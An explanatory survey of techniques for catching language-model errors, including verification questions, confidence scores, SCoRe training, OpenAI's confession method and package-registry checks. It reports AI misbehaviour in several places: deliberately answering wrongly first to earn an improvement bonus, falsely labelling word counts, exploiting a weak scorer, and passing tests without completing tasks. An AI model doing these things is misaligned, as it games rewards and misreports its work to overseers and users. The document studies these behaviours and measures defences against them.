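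A model checks its answer better when it can't see its draft, because it tends to repeat claims it can see. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B to list people of a given profession born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right, yet it answered about 70% of individual questions about birthplaces correctly. When the model could see the draft while answering these questions, 29% of the names in its final lists were right. Without the draft, the figure was 32% when it answered the questions separately and 36% when it answered them together.

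Most of the improvement came from asking specific questions, and hiding the draft added a little more. The lists also became much shorter. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of right ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The model discarded over a third of its correct answers, and most of the remaining names were still wrong.

A model can also state its confidence with each answer, so that software can hold back the doubtful ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 trivia questions with two models. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. Comparing each answer with three further attempts at the same question did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790. The first model repeated four of its nine errors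 in all three attempts, and the second repeated two of its eight, so agreement made these errors look certain.

The high scores are imprecise because there were so few errors. They may also not carry over to longer text, since stated confidence in biographies differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers in equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. A system that withheld answers below that cut-off would therefore sometimes withhold or release one because of how it had worded the request.

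### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models often seem to check their answers unprompted. They reach an answer, write something like "let me double-check", and go through the problem again before replying. *First Try Matters*, a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, examined what eight reasoning models did after first writing down an answer, using five sets of maths problems. The later reflection mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it.

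The reflection may still be useful. If the first answer is usually right, a good check will usually confirm it. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after the first complete answer, so they would have missed any wrong step a model corrected before then. Still, training models on examples with more reflection mainly improved their first answers, and did not make them much better at correcting wrong ones.

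Cutting the reflection short once a candidate answer had appeared reduced reasoning tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%. The later checks evidently helped, though only a little for their length. This seems to conflict with the very small blind spot that Tsui found in reasoning models, but Tsui planted the errors, and planted errors are probably easier for a model to detect than its own.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

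Developers can also train a model to improve on its first answer in a second attempt. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes those more likely. If developers simply let the model answer twice and reward it when the second answer is right, the model can learn to give its best answer first and repeat it, which earns the same reward without any correction.

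SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, deals with this in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer while penalising the model for changing how it writes its first one, so the only way to improve is to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant greater than 1. Turning a wrong answer right earns the bonus, while spoiling a right answer costs the same amount.

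A bonus for improvement could teach the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If training credited the total points to both attempts, the model would score highest by answering wrongly and then correctly, which would earn 1 + α points, compared with 2 for two right answers. SCoRe counters this by attaching the bonus to the second attempt, rewarding the first for being right, and continuing to penalise large departures from the original model.

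The results on a set of competition maths problems, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, suggest that this worked:

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The first attempts improved, so the model was not deliberately doing worse on them. In a test of another Gemini model on short programming tasks, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two tasks out of 164.

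More surprisingly, the last two columns show that the share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer hardly changed. Nearly all of the benefit on the second attempt came from abandoning fewer right answers. In Lee's arithmetic, SCoRe mainly reduced *k*, the rate at which right answers turn wrong.

SCoRe requires problems with known answers. It trained the model to respond to a standard prompt saying there might be an error. Software can send that prompt automatically, so no user has to object. But the training gives the model no new information about an obscure library.

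### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that is rewarded for reporting its faults instead of fixing them. The model answers as usual, then writes a separate report when the software prompts it. In the report, it lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether the answer achieved it, and mentions any uncertainties or judgment calls. Another model scores this confession for honesty alone, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer.

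In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, although the real counts were different. Its confession said it had tried to meet the requirement and failed.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a fault is usually easier than producing a convincing excuse, even though the scoring model can make mistakes too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer with code that only passes the tests. Tricking the scorer then earns more for the main answer. But if an excuse would also fool the scorer half the time, and the scorer would accept an honest admission more often, honesty earns more in the confession.

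They tested this with the word-count task. The scorer was bad at counting, and during training the model learned to exploit that in its answers. The same scorer judged the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI reports that, on average across all its tests, the model broke its instructions and did not admit it in 4.4% of responses. That figure would be low for a model that rarely misbehaved, even if it never confessed. The breakdown for the five hallucination tests, which *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* takes from the original paper by Joglekar and colleagues, is more informative.

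| | Confessed to a fabrication | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Had fabricated something | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Had not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to 95.3%, so some responses fell outside these four groups. The model admitted about 93% of its fabrications. It also confessed to fabricating in about 21% of the cases where it had not.

The high rate of admission suggests that the model often had usable information about these errors once it had written them, as did most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues asked about package names. A model could also reach such a rate partly by confessing whenever a question was obscure, and the false confessions fit that explanation. OpenAI found that most of the missed cases came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were unclear or because the model had not realised it was wrong. A model that takes its own fabrication for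 a fact is an example of the second.

The model had some of this ability before it was trained to confess. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later round of training, and found that the model already did well on answers without faults before that round. On answers with faults, training mainly turned statements of uncertainty into clear admissions. They also note that the model can draw on its hidden states from the original answer while it confesses, which another model reading the text can't do. They have not yet measured whether this helps.

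Training a model to confess could affect its ordinary answers, because both use the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small set of added parameters to do the honest reporting, which the software switches off while the model writes its answer. It also describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more willing to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them.

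A confession still comes after the error. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to monitor models, and says they reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. For the user to benefit, the software would have to request the confession before showing the answer, then act on any problem it revealed. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that they still hoped to test confessions at larger scale.

### Looking up the package names

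Software package registries publish complete lists of package names, which are a far better source than the model's memory. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven defences against invented names, on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. These are the Python results for the default setting and three of the defences.

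| Label | What it does | Packages named | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Picks tokens with ordinary randomness | 79,965 | 24.7% |
| Greedy | Always picks the most probable token | 47,796 | 19.3% |
| S-Ref (Self-Refine) | Has the model criticise and rewrite its list, up to five times | 39,465 | 19.0% |
| RAG (retrieval) | Puts five entries from the package registry into the prompt | 59,910 | 11.5% |

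On average, up to five rounds of self-criticism did hardly better than greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, and the model named about half as many packages as before. The effect also varied widely between models. Self-Refine cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 24.5% to 10.8% but raised it for the larger DeepSeek model from 12.6% to 26.4%. For those two models, the default and greedy rates are identical in all four languages, which would be surprising if the default runs involved random choices.

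Retrieval worked best in Python, Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript, it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate of invented names by 12.7 percentage points. The likely cause is a poor index or search, since the registry itself is reliable. Tran similarly found that retrieved sentences lacking the answer led models to give up correct answers.

The comparison also included prompts that told the model to install a package that does not exist, as in the `dotenv-vault-lite` request. Gemma 4B's rate of invented Python names was 77.2% by default and 79.1% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so it can't help when the user's message has made the false name probable. Self-Refine reduced the rate to 37.7% and retrieval to 11.4%. The defences worked much less well in other cases, and for the smallest Gemma model in Ruby, none improved on the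 default rate of 83.7%.

A better list of packages does not guarantee better code. When the models wrote whole programs, Self-Refine increased the number of both real and invented packages. That test did not include retrieval, and these results may not hold for larger models.

### Making invented names impossible

Instead of giving the model a list and hoping that it uses it, software can enforce the list. PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, watches the text as the model writes it. Most of the time it does nothing. Once the model has written `pip install`, the command that installs Python packages, PackMonitor compares each possible next token with a list of 706,618 registered names. If *A* is the set of tokens that could still lead to one of those names, and *p* is the model's original probability, the new probability of a token *v* is

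p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all *u* in *A*,

when *v* is in *A*, and zero otherwise. The model can end the name only where a registered name ends.

A model might try to install "google-protobuf", because Python programs import that library as `google.protobuf`. The registry has no package by that name, so PackMonitor prevents the model from finishing it. Across five models, the rate of invented names after `pip install` fell to zero, which follows from the design. Responses took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. The increase was this small partly because PackMonitor prepares its index in advance, which would take over four seconds if done for each response.

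This guarantee has limits. PackMonitor does not check package lists in configuration files, for instance, and a registered package may be the wrong one for the task. The formula can also hide the model's uncertainty from the user. If the model had put 95% of its probability on tokens that would lead to invented names, PackMonitor scales the remaining 5% up to 100%, and the user sees an ordinary command with a real name to which the model had given a low probability. A warning whenever PackMonitor blocks a high-probability name would preserve some of the information lost in this rescaling.

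Developers can also use the registry to change the model itself. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on examples without invented packages, which reduced its rate of inventing packages from 16.1% to 2.7%. But its score on a standard coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler method, BOUND, which finds the parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones and adds a small number of parameters there. Training then makes the invented names less likely and keeps the real ones. The rate of invented names fell by 65.4% on new requests for package recommendations, but by only 12.8% when the same models wrote code. Most of the improvement in recommending packages evidently did not carry over to using them.

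### Error messages in place of objections

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and read the results. If an agent had written the Rowbank script, it could have run the script and received an error message that the module has no attribute `drop_repeats`. The user supplied the same information in the original exchange, but the agent would have had it before the user saw any code. The agent could also have gone further than the user by listing the functions in the installed library or opening its documentation to find the right name instead of guessing again.

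*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen et al., 2023) describes an early version of this method. Models ran their code against tests, explained the code and revised it, which improved accuracy by up to 12% on tasks that came with tests. However, a failed test shows only that something is wrong. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023), GPT-4 successfully repaired failing programs 33% of the time when it worked from its own explanation of the fault, and 53% of the time when it worked from a human programmer's.

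A missing function is relatively easy to catch because the error message names it, but other false claims can go unnoticed when the code runs successfully. The first Rowbank reply also said that the function keeps the first copy of each row. If the duplicate rows in the test data are identical, their contents don't show which copy was kept. Only a test with rows that match in some columns and differ in others would reveal that the claim was false.

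Some impossible requests also produce code that runs. For example, Dasu and colleagues requested a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly with fixed memory. Code written for this request can pass every small test and fail only when the stream grows. Running code also doesn't reveal malicious packages with invented names, since they install without an error, and it doesn't test what the model writes around the code, such as a claim about a licence or when a function was added.

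Who writes the tests also matters. An agent that believes something false about a function may build the same belief into its test. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests may write code that passes them without completing the task, the kind of shortcut that confessions are meant to reveal.

### What checking costs

Most checks remove some correct material along with the errors. Readers can calculate the two effects separately for methods with reported counts of the items a model named.

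| Method and test | False items removed | Correct items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, lists of people | 77% | 36% |
| Greedy decoding, Python packages | 53% | 36% |
| Self-Refine, Python packages | 62% | 47% |
| Retrieval, Python packages | 65% | 12% |
| PackMonitor, Python packages (DeepSeek-Coder) | 100% | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. For packages, "correct" means only that the name exists, and a shorter list may not have lost anything the user needed. Greedy decoding scored best on the relevance of the recommended packages. But the two methods that consult a registry lose far fewer real names than the others. A model working from memory has to drop whatever it doubts, including true things it remembers poorly.

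Time is a smaller problem for most of these methods. In Liu and colleagues' tests of PackMonitor, self-refinement took 1.05 to 1.94 times as long as an ordinary response, and combining it with retrieval took up to 2.65 times as long. A coding agent may need many more rounds, but the user would otherwise spend time running the code and reporting the error.

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of their confessions will tend to be false alarms. In the hallucination tests, the GPT-5 model fabricated something in over 40% of its responses because OpenAI had chosen questions that provoke fabrication. Suppose instead that only 5% of responses contain a fabrication, and that the model still confesses in 93% of those and in 21% of the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, it would make about 47 true confessions and 200 false ones, so about four out of five would be false. The real rates in everyday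 use may be quite different.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the software does next. If it responds to doubt about a package name by searching the registry, a false alarm wastes a fraction of a second. If the model instead abstains or picks another answer, the user loses a correct one. Using the 5% figure again, a model that withdrew every answer it had flagged as wrong would avoid 47 errors and lose 200 good responses. Tests that give no credit for abstaining would penalise such a model heavily, and in this case many users would probably agree with the penalty.
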